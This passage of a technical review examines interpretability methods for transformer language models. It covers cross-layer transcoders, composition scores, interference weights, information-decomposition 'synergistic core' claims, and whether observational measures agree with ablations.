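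Laptev and colleagues also deleted matched features to see whether their successors would switch off. Deleting the closest match worked much better than deleting a random one of the five closest. Success suggests that the component helped to write the feature if the match is in an update, but if the match is in the previous stream, the stream could simply have carried the feature forward. For two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9, deleting a strength of 10 along the first lowers the stream along the second by 9, whatever the layer does.

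None of their categories shows whether a layer reads a feature. If a layer reads a feature and writes something unrelated, the feature looks the same as one that every layer ignores.

### Treating a persistent signal as one feature

A chain of similar features is also tedious to interpret, because each layer's autoencoder learns the same signal again as a separately numbered feature. One remedy is to use a single feature to represent the signal in every layer where it appears.

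This approach builds on transcoders. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda describe a transcoder as a wider MLP layer, with few units active at once, that imitates one of the model's own MLP blocks. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer version at Anthropic for an 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A cross-layer feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output of that layer and every later one. With $x^l$ for the stream at layer $l$, $a^l$ for the activations of that layer's features and $\hat y^l$ for the imitated output,

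$$a^l = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W^l_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x^l\right), \qquad \hat y^l = \sum_{k \le l} W^{k \to l}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^k,$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

Ameisen and colleagues then draw a graph for one prompt. The strength of a link between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by how strongly the second reads what the first wrote, with attention weights and the normalization scale held at their values on that prompt. The calculation includes copying along the residual connections, so the graph needs no separate nodes for carrying the signal. If a feature in layer 3 writes a signal that a feature in layer 15 reads, the graph can show a single link between them.

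That is already true of transcoders trained on one layer each, but the cross-layer version also removes repeated rewriting. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole path with features in layer 1. On ordinary text, the path from input to output averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with single-layer ones.

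The shorter path in a cross-layer graph is easier to follow, but the model may not have taken it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that in the single-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph shows none of this. If the model works that way, the cross-layer graph leaves out the layers that used the signal.

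The training objective encourages such shortcuts. It penalizes each active feature according to the length of everything the feature writes, joined into one vector. If A and C in the three-component example are MLP blocks, an accurate imitation would use one feature that reads slot 1 and writes $a$, and another that reads slot 2 and writes $c$. But $a$ and $c$ both equal $s$, so a single feature could read slot 1 and write both. (Features can't be negative, so each would need a partner for $s = -1$.) The two separate features write vectors of length 1 each, for a total of 2, while the merged feature writes one of length $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Merging lowers the penalty without adding any error.

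The merged version reproduces every activation exactly, but its graph has no link from A to C. If we set $a$ to 0, $c$ falls to 0 in the real network but doesn't change in the merged version.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports this failure in a small network that computes a known Boolean function. The transcoder turned a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Nobody knows the true steps in a real model, so neither explanation can be assumed to be right.

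Cross-layer transcoders only approximate MLP blocks. The largest ones that Ameisen and colleagues trained had a normalized error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each prompt, they add the missing part back as an error term so that the graph's totals match the model exactly. An error term sends input to later features but receives none, so if an MLP block reads a signal and writes something that the transcoder fails to capture, the graph will not show that the block read the signal.

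These gaps accumulate along a path:

| Transcoder | Share of important nodes' input that the graph explains | Share of influence on the output that it traces back to the prompt | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| Single-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

If each step explains 0.80 of its input, 2.3 steps explain about $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$. The same calculation gives 0.40 for the single-layer graphs, and both results are close to the measured values. The advantage of cross-layer features in the second column therefore probably comes almost entirely from their shorter paths, which also make their graphs suspect.

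On unusual inputs, most of the nodes can be error terms. When Ameisen and colleagues used a prompt with scrambled letters to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, the model refused. They could not trace the cause of the refusal because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term.

A head reads the stream partly to determine which positions to attend to. These graphs hold attention fixed, so they leave out this kind of reading. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows the earlier "Sally" leading directly to the prediction "Sally". It omits the interesting part of the computation, which is that the earlier "Aunt" led the model to attend to that position.

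Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs by ablating features in the real model. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that ablating the first had on the second. They also made matching changes in the model and in its imitation. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they agreed much less after further layers. The graphs are therefore least reliable for effects that pass through many layers.

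### What the weights can show

A component can read a signal only if its input weights respond to the signal's direction. Checking this requires no data, so inputs that happen to vary together cannot create a false link. The composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced, compares the directions that one head writes with those that a later head reads:

$$CS(W_1, W_2) = \frac{\lVert W_1 W_2 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_1 \rVert_F \, \lVert W_2 \rVert_F}$$

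$W_1$ is the matrix that turns the earlier head's input into its output, and $W_2$ is one of the matrices through which the later head reads the stream. The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions that the earlier one writes. In the three-component example, the score is correctly 1 from A to C and 0 from A to B, even though the outputs of all three are perfectly correlated. The number of layers between the heads doesn't affect the score, because the stream carries each direction unchanged.

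The results are less clear for trained models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, calculated the score for heads in GPT-2 small that earlier interventions had shown to interact. These heads did not reliably score higher than random heads.

By a rough calculation, two unrelated heads in a stream of 768 dimensions score about 0.036, because random directions overlap slightly. If one of the 64 directions an earlier head writes coincides exactly with one of the 64 that a later head reads, and all the directions are equally strong, the score rises only to 0.039. But if we score the matching direction separately, it gets 0.125, while the other 63 remain at about 0.036.

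Merullo and colleagues separate the directions with singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part reads one direction and writes one direction. They label heads by layer and number, counting from 0, so 9.9 is head 9 in the tenth layer. In the task of completing a sentence with the right name, they found these connections:

| Writes | Reads | Parts that stand out | What the signal conveys |
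|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 7.9 | two | whether a word has appeared before |
| 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 | 9.9 | mainly one in each head | which name to avoid, by its position |
| 8.3 | 9.9 | one | possibly which earlier words fit the context |
| 4.11 | 5.5 | none | which token came before (needed for induction) |

The strongest part of 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts.

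They then tested whether head 9.9 uses these signals. This head copies the name it attends to, so they measured its attention to the right name minus its attention to the first mention of the wrong one. Removing the highest-scoring part of a single earlier head generally lowered this difference by 7 to 14%, but doing so for head 7.3 had little effect.

They also replaced the whole output of 8.10 with multiples of a single direction taken from its weights. The multiple determined whether 9.9 avoided the first name or the second, whatever the names were. Random heads and other parts did not have this effect, which is good evidence that 9.9 reads that direction.

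The chosen directions carry only part of the signal. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the top part of each earlier head, the attention difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3. Swapping these parts between sentences with opposite name orders removed 97.5% of the correct name's lead but changed the model's answer in only 35% of cases.

The last two rows of the table show that a score can be a poor guide to actual use. Head 8.3 has a strong connection to 9.9, yet removing it changed the attention difference in the naming task by less than 0.01. On web text, adding its direction to the stream shifted 9.9's attention slightly on average, but inconsistently. The connection may matter on other inputs, or hardly at all. Heads 4.11 and 5.5 are of the types that work together in induction, but no part of their connection stands out. A low score therefore does not prove that two heads do not interact.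 They might use many weak directions, or interact through a component between them, which the score does not cover.

The method is also harder to apply to newer models. Many of them encode position by rotating the vectors that attention heads compare to compute attention weights, and Merullo and colleagues could not calculate the score cleanly for connections through those vectors.

### Connections that carry nothing on real inputs

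Models store more features than the stream has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap, and unrelated features are weakly connected. In 256 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in absolute value. Among 4,096 of them, the largest similarity to any given direction would usually exceed 0.2, so some connections will look substantial by chance.

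In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer that they trained at Anthropic. It has a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced the MLP block with a transcoder and multiplied out the weights to get one number for every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million.

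They scored these connections in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's prediction error when they remove the connection, so a negative value means that the connection does harm. Effectiveness estimates how much the connection changes the output probabilities, in either direction:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

Here $a$ lists what the connection adds to each token's logit, and the variance weights each token by its probability $p$. A large connection scores low if it only promotes very unlikely tokens. Adding 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.01% gives 0.00045, whereas adding 0.5 to one with a probability of 30% gives 0.026, nearly 60 times as much.

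When the model spells ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the largest direct connection to the output after the token "IN" favours "utions". A researcher who looked only at the weights would have picked out this connection first. Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, the connection can only do harm, and Turner and colleagues found that it does. The harm is small because other routes outweigh it, and the connection is about a thousandth as effective as the strongest ones from "IN".

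For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest connections are also useful, but across the model, helpful and harmful connections occur at every size. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the prediction error by about 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful.

That still leaves many true connections. In a random sample, 47.6% of connections helped on average, many of them only slightly. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and features are not the best units for describing this model, and that better units might make more of the connections unnecessary.

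Two real inputs can also cancel each other out. For example, one feature responds to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive connections come from token positions. Position also reaches the feature through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the two inputs add up to a nearly constant value. Either connection alone would suggest that the feature tracks position.

Measuring helpfulness means removing connections one at a time and running the model on a great deal of text, which takes a lot of computation even for a model this small. For larger models, Ameisen and colleagues use a correction that takes less. They multiply each connection's weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together, so a large weight between features that are never active together becomes zero. This removes many meaningless connections, but it brings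 back the dependence on recorded activity that using weights had avoided. It can also discard real influence. If one feature always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so the correction sets their connection to zero.

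## Do observational measures agree with interventions on the same network?

An observational measure can agree with interventions about which components matter most to a network's output, or about which components act on which others. Most studies that use both kinds of measure on one network check only whether the high-scoring components matter to the output.

Patrawala and colleagues went further by altering one layer's update, and they saw the next layer respond. Nobody appears to have run a similar check on Granger causality or any other predictive score across all the heads of a language model.

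*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim for a predictive score. It reports that language models develop a "synergistic core" in their middle layers, where heads combine information that no single head carries, and compares this core to a similar pattern in the human brain.

### Redundancy and synergy

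Suppose two sources, $X_1$ and $X_2$, give information about a target $Y$. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, splits this information into four parts:

$$I(Y; X_1, X_2) = \mathrm{Red} + \mathrm{Unq}_1 + \mathrm{Unq}_2 + \mathrm{Syn}$$

Redundant information is available from either source alone, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. In the example from Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, two bits reveal a message only when combined, so the information they carry about it is purely synergistic.

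The mutual information between one source and the target equals the redundant part plus that source's unique part. This gives three equations for four unknowns, so the researcher has to add a rule for calculating redundancy. A common choice, which Riedl and Rosas (2026) discuss in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, is minimum mutual information (MMI):

$$\mathrm{Red} = \min\{I(X_1; Y),\, I(X_2; Y)\}$$

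The equations then determine the synergy:

$$\mathrm{Syn} = I(Y; X_1, X_2) - I(Y; X_1) - I(Y; X_2) + \mathrm{Red}$$

Any overestimate of redundancy therefore produces an equal overestimate of synergy. MMI can overestimate redundancy because it compares only how much the two sources reveal and ignores whether they reveal the same thing. Here are its results for coin flips:

| Target $Y$ | Redundant | Unique (each source) | Synergistic |
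|---|---|---|---|
| One coin, which both sources copy | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Whether two independent coins differ | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| The results of two independent coins, one per source | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

In the last row, each source supplies a different bit, so each should have 1 bit of unique information. MMI instead gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that MMI can assign redundancy to uncorrelated sources.

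Integrated information decomposition applies the same idea to a pair of signals over time. It starts with the information that the current values of both signals give about their next values,

$$I(X^1_t, X^2_t\,;\; X^1_{t+1}, X^2_{t+1}),$$

and splits it into 16 parts, one for each combination of a type of information now and a type at the next step. Two of these parts matter here. Persistent redundancy is information that is redundant at both steps, and persistent synergy is information that is synergistic at both.

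### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave each model 60 short prompts, with tasks that ranged from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and had it generate 100 tokens per prompt. At every token, they recorded the length of each head's output vector, which gave one series of 100 numbers per head. They then calculated persistent synergy and persistent redundancy for every pair of heads and averaged each measure over the pairs that included a given head. They ranked the heads on each measure and subtracted one rank from the other.

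Heads in the middle layers ranked as mostly synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers as mostly redundant. The pattern appeared in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the researchers scored experts (MLP blocks, of which the model uses only a few for each token) instead of heads.

To test whether the transformer architecture alone might produce this pattern, they repeated the analysis on saved copies of Pythia-1B from different stages of training. The pattern was absent from the earliest copies and emerged gradually during training, which is good evidence that it depends on learning. The result does not show that the total amount of synergy grew, because a ranking orders the heads even when their scores hardly differ.

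In the first of three interventions, the researchers switched off heads one after another, starting with the most synergistic, while the model processed text that the intact model had generated. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much the next-token probabilities differed between the altered and intact models. In all four models tested, switching heads off in this order changed the predictions more than switching them off in random order.

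The second intervention added random noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell much more when these were the most synergistic heads than when they were chosen at random. It fell least when they were the most redundant heads.

Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, training the synergistic half gave the best accuracy. Its advantage, measured by Hedges' $g$, was about 1.4 over a random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. Hedges' $g$ is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs, so a large value can reflect a small gain if the runs were very consistent. There were only five runs per condition. With supervised training on worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.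 The researchers suggest that supervised training encourages memorization, which could happen in any part of the model.

The ranking therefore agrees with interventions on which heads matter to the output, even though the score uses only the lengths of vectors.

### A follow-up on Qwen3

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, applied the same scores to Qwen3-8B-Base as it answered ten GSM8K questions. They call persistent synergy "composition" and persistent redundancy "preservation". Composition again dominated in the middle layers, but the shape of the profile depended on which outputs they recorded. When they used only MLP outputs, composition rose gradually with depth. The distinct region in the middle to later layers appeared only when they combined MLP and attention outputs.

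They then intervened on whole layers in four ways:

| Intervention on layer $s$ | What can respond |
|---|---|
| Skip it while the model reads the prompt and writes the answer | every later layer |
| Skip it only while the model reads the prompt | later layers, including while the model writes the answer |
| Subtract its update from the input of one later layer | that later layer only |
| The same, but only at the positions of generated tokens | that later layer only, within the answer |

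The first two interventions measure total effects, and the others measure direct effects. Zhang and colleagues use the same score as Csordás and colleagues, and their formula for the direct effects correctly subtracts only the layer's own update.

Across the four interventions, the middle layers tended to produce the largest changes. Ablating individual heads in Gemma3-12B-IT gave a matching result. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the heads with the highest composition scores first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they first removed the heads with the highest preservation scores.

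This agreement is between two profiles over depth that are both high in the middle layers, and any other quantity that peaks there would agree with the interventions equally well. A more demanding test would compare the two measures on individual pairs of layers. The interventions give a number for each pair, and the composition score could too, so one could check whether pairs with high composition also have strong direct effects.

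### Important heads need not influence each other

Suppose a model's answer depends on two heads that write directly to the output, and neither reads what the other writes. Ablating either head damages the answer but doesn't change what the other head writes. So damage from ablation shows that a head matters to the output, but it isn't evidence that information passes between that head and the heads with which it scored highly.

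We could test whether pairs of heads with high synergy interact more than other pairs from the same layers. For each of many pairs, we would replace one head's output with its output from a different prompt and record whether the other head's output changes.

There are two reasons to expect a poor match. The scores relate each token to the next, whereas a head's most direct effect on later layers happens at the same token. They also use only the lengths of the output vectors, although a head can pass on information by changing its output's direction. In the three-component example, where the lengths never vary, the scores would be zero even for A and C.

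The ablations also cannot separate the effect of synergy from the effect of depth. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compared the most synergistic heads, which cluster in the middle layers, with heads from anywhere in the model. Removing many heads from neighbouring layers may also remove main heads and their backups together, which would do more damage than removing the same number from across the model. A better control would ablate randomly chosen heads from the same layers, in the same numbers, but the researchers do not describe one.

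They discuss an apparent conflict with earlier research, which found that models tolerate the loss of middle layers fairly well. They argue that those studies used tasks that require little integration of information. This could explain why noise in the middle layers hurt performance on MATH. It is a less convincing explanation for their first ablation experiment, which used their own 60 prompts, many of which only require correcting a sentence or naming parts of speech.

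### Can heads that do not interact score highly?

Two kinds of common input could affect the scores. A single token, such as a full stop, might change the output of many heads at once. Slower changes in the text, such as a move from dialogue to description, might affect them for many tokens in a row.

We can work out what each would do from the formula Zhang and colleagues give, which uses MMI. Suppose two signals are completely independent, and each one's current value gives $i$ bits about its own next value. Together they give $2i$ bits about the next pair of values. To calculate persistent synergy, we start with these $2i$ bits, subtract $4i$ for the four cases in which both signals predict one of the next values or one signal predicts both, and add back $2i$ for the two cases in which a signal predicts its own next value.

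The total at this point is 0, as it should be for signals that do not interact. But the formula has two more terms, which cover redundancy. The signals predict the next pair equally well, so MMI counts $i$ bits as redundant between them, even though they predict different halves of the pair. The same thing happens with the roles of the current and next values exchanged. The result is

$$\text{persistent synergy} = 0 + i + i = 2i.$$

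All the information the two signals carry about the future counts as synergy. If one signal is more predictable than the other, persistent synergy is twice the smaller of their values.

The table below gives results for Gaussian signals. In the first three rows, each value of a slow signal is nine-tenths of the previous one plus a random change. Neither signal influences the other in any row.

| The two signals | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
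|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of one slow signal | 1.20 bits | 0 |
| One slow signal, with separate white noise of equal variance added to each copy | 0.16 bit | 0.03 bit |
| Two independent slow signals | 0 | 2.40 bits |
| Two independent signals with no memory | 0 | 0 |

A signal that drives all heads in the same way mainly produces redundancy, but slow changes that affect different heads separately can produce a lot of apparent synergy. For instance, one head's output vector might be longer throughout a quotation and another's throughout a passage about money. If quotations and money occur independently in the text, these heads would score as strongly synergistic even if no information passed between them.

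It is not entirely clear which redundancy rule produced the original results. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give an older rule in their paper, which takes the smaller of the two amounts for each value of the target and then averages, while Riedl and Rosas report that the study used MMI. Both rules give the same wrong answer for the two independent coins, so switching between them would not fix the problem.

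The calculation might also account for another resemblance to the brain. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues treated the pairwise scores as links in a network. The synergy network had high global efficiency, meaning that short, strong paths connect most heads. The redundancy network was more modular, with tight groups joined by weaker links. If heads with slow, independent signals have high synergy scores with one another, they would form a densely connected network. Heads that follow the same signal would form groups in the redundancy network. Both patterns could therefore appear even if no head acted on another.

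### Slow signals in real activations

Trained models do contain slow signals of this kind. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar a layer's activations are at two token positions separated by a lag $\tau$:

$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau} \cdot \phi^{(\ell)}_T\right]$$

Here $\phi^{(\ell)}_t$ is the activation vector of layer $\ell$ at position $t$, shifted and rescaled so that its mean is zero and its average squared length is 1. The sum of these values over all lags rose with depth in five language models, including Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The number of consecutive tokens for which a typical sparse-autoencoder feature stayed active also rose with depth.

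Some of this could arise because certain features are active very often. To check, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the token positions within each text, which keeps the frequency of every feature but destroys the order. Most of the growth in persistence disappeared, and the correlation between positions fell to a constant that reflects only the average activation of each text.

They also intervened by removing single features from the activations. Removing a persistent feature during a stretch where it was active lowered the correlation with the end of that stretch by 3 to 13%. Removing a feature that was active at the start but did not persist lowered it by at most 0.7%. Some of the slow change therefore comes from features that stay active for many tokens.

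These results make the alternative explanation plausible but don't prove it. Cagnetta and Acevedo studied whole-layer activations rather than the lengths of individual heads' outputs, and they did not calculate synergy. Their depth profile also fits the explanation only partly. When they subtracted each text's average activation, the total rose through the first half of the model and then roughly levelled off. If slow signals alone explained synergy, it should therefore be high in the late layers too, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found mostly redundancy there. For the explanation to hold, late heads would have to follow shared signals more than middle heads do, perhaps because they all help to predict the same next token.

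The core's absence from untrained models does not resolve the question either, because the slow signals also develop during training. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a small transformer on an artificial language with a known hierarchy, in which hidden variables govern pairs of tokens, then groups of four, and so on. Before training, the correlation between positions was the same at every lag. Each time the model learned another level of the hierarchy, a new step appeared in the curve of correlation against lag.

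Two fairly simple tests could separate interaction from slow change:

- **Pair heads across prompts.** Take one head's series from one prompt and the other head's series from a different prompt. Each series keeps its own slow changes, but the heads can no longer have influenced each other. In the example with two independent slow signals, the score would stay at 2.40 bits.
- **Score heads in the same layer on a fixed text.** Such heads cannot affect each other at any token position, so any synergy between them must have another source.

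Shuffling each series over time would be less useful because it would destroy both the slow changes and any interaction, so a drop in the score could come from losing either.

### The defence of information decomposition

After co-writing the study of the synergistic core, Rosas published a general defence of these methods with Riedl. They argue that claims that systems are "more than the sum of their parts" are usually too vague to compare or refute. Mutual information and similar measures do not help much, because they combine redundancy and synergy in one number. A decomposition separates the two, so researchers can at least make claims that could be proved false.

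That is a fair argument for the concepts, but their guidelines set a stricter standard of evidence than the study they defend. They ask researchers to show that a synergy score reflects interaction rather than shared cues, autocorrelation or a biased estimate. For time series, they recommend comparing the data with versions shuffled in blocks, which preserves short-range structure. They also suggest first testing any method on simple cases with known answers, including one where each source carries only unique information. MMI gives the wrong answer for the two independent coins, which are such a case.

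Riedl's study of groups of language-model agents controlled for autocorrelation and included a second measure of redundancy, so these checks are feasible. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues describe no comparison with shuffled data. They do acknowledge that they did not analyze MLP blocks in the models where they scored heads, and that the length of a vector captures little of what a head's output contains.

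The guidelines also state that decomposing recorded data does not by itself justify a causal conclusion, and they recommend ablation to support one. Riedl and Rosas then describe the core as causally necessary for capabilities that require integration, based on the ablations. But ablating a head removes everything it does, not only its contribution to synergy. The evidence supports the claim that many heads with high scores are important, but whether they are important because they integrate information from one another remains untested.

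### Similar streams with different effects

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) compared similarity scores with interventions more directly in *Ablate and Rescue*. They trained a 781-million-parameter language model with four parallel residual streams. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams, writes its output back to them in varying proportions, and mixes the streams with one another.

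In the middle layers, CKA divided the streams into two groups. Streams 0 and 2 were highly similar, as were streams 1 and 3. To see whether similar streams were interchangeable, the researchers used a method from genetics, where biologists disable a gene and then test whether restoring it brings back the lost function. They did the following at each layer:

1. Run the model normally, record all four streams, and hold the mixing weights at their recorded values from then on.
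2. Set streams $i$ and $j$ to zero and measure the KL divergence from the original predictions, $L_{-i,-j}$.
3. Restore stream $i$ from the recording, leave stream $j$ at zero, and measure the divergence again, $L_{+i,-j}$.

The recovery is the share of the damage that the restored stream undoes:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{+i,-j}}{L_{-i,-j}}$$

These are the averages over layers:

| Streams set to zero | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
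|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.40% | 58.69% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.61% | 74.78% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.14% | 66.45% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.47% | 81.10% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.56% | 82.42% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.80% | 71.51% |

Streams 1 and 3 had high CKA, but restoring stream 3 recovered 82.42% of the damage, while restoring stream 1 recovered only 66.56%. Streams 2 and 3 belonged to different CKA groups but gave almost equal recoveries. The groups therefore did not predict which streams would have similar effects. Part of this disagreement was inevitable, because CKA gives each pair of streams a single score, which cannot show whether one stream matters more than the other.

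Stream 1 probably contributes less to the output than the other streams do. This is a simpler explanation of the result for streams 1 and 3 than Peng and colleagues' interpretation, which is that stream 3 compensates for stream 1. Restoring stream 3 leaves only stream 1 missing, so a recovery of 82.42% means that losing stream 1 alone does about 18% of the damage done by losing both. In the table, recovery was between 81 and 85% whenever stream 1 was the one left at zero, whichever other stream the researchers had restored.

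High recovery from restoring either stream is also weaker evidence of redundancy than it appears. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. Suppose two streams each add 1 to the same logit and neither compensates when the other is removed. Removing both lowers the logit by 2 and removing one lowers it by 1, so removing both produces four times the KL divergence, and restoring either stream gives a recovery of 75%. The results for streams 0 and 2, which Peng and colleagues call redundant, are close to this value. The real changes were often too large for the square rule to hold exactly, but establishing redundancy would still require comparing changes in the logits themselves.

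### Parts that change and parts that matter

Researchers who study fine-tuning often look for the layers that change most, assuming that these layers produce the new behavior. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets covering sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

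For each head, they compared the attention weights on the same text before and after fine-tuning, again with KL divergence. They scored the importance of each connection with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching it. They then added up the scores of the 400 most important connections, layer by layer.

The layers where attention changed most were often not the most causally important ones. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly related to causal importance.

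They also patched the top 400 connections directly, because gradients only approximate the effect of patching. Performance fell by 79 to 86%, compared with 44 to 67% for 400 random connections, which supports their ranking. The damage from patching random connections is puzzling, though, because 400 is only about 1.2% of the connections in GPT-2 small. Conmy and colleagues had overwritten nearly all the connections in the same model and barely changed its predictions on their task.

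The measurements of change and importance can both be correct even though they disagree. A layer may do something essential that fine-tuning leaves unchanged, and a head's attention may shift a great deal between positions that contribute little to the answer. Comparing activations before and after training shows where the model changed, but researchers still have to intervene to find out which parts it relies on.

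### Systems with known wiring

Nobody knows the full mechanism of a trained language model, so when two measures disagree, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by studying a chip whose organization is known because engineers designed it. They applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, which was used in early home computers, while it ran the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

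One of the methods was to test for Granger causality between regions of the chip, using the combined activity of the transistors in each region. Some of the links it found matched the known design, such as the registers' influence on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong the analysis also reported a link between two parts of the instruction decoder that actually work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording add that even the correct links did little to explain how the chip works.

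Interventions also had limits. When researchers disabled a chip's transistors one at a time, 1,565 had no effect on any of the three games tested and 1,560 stopped all three. Some of the others stopped only one game, because they perform basic operations that one game happens to need and another does not. The lesions correctly showed which transistors each game depended on, but a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly, that the chip has transistors specifically for Donkey Kong, one of the games.

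The clearest agreement between an observational measure and interventions comes from small artificial networks. In *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021), Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues trained networks on data in which a protected attribute, such as gender, was related to the correct label. They used their measure of information flow about a chosen message, here the protected attribute, to quantify how much information about it each connection carried. They then pruned connections and measured how much the bias in the output fell.

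Pruning connections with larger flows about the attribute generally reduced the bias more. Flows estimated only from recorded activity were therefore useful for choosing where to intervene. The researchers also measured flows about the correct label, which helped them look for connections they could remove without losing much accuracy.

It is uncertain how well this would work in a transformer. In a small network without residual connections, each connection feeds directly into the next unit's sum, so the information it carries usually has some effect. In a transformer, a connection can have a large flow even if the receiving component doesn't use the information, like the connection from A to B in the three-component example, and pruning such a connection would change nothing.
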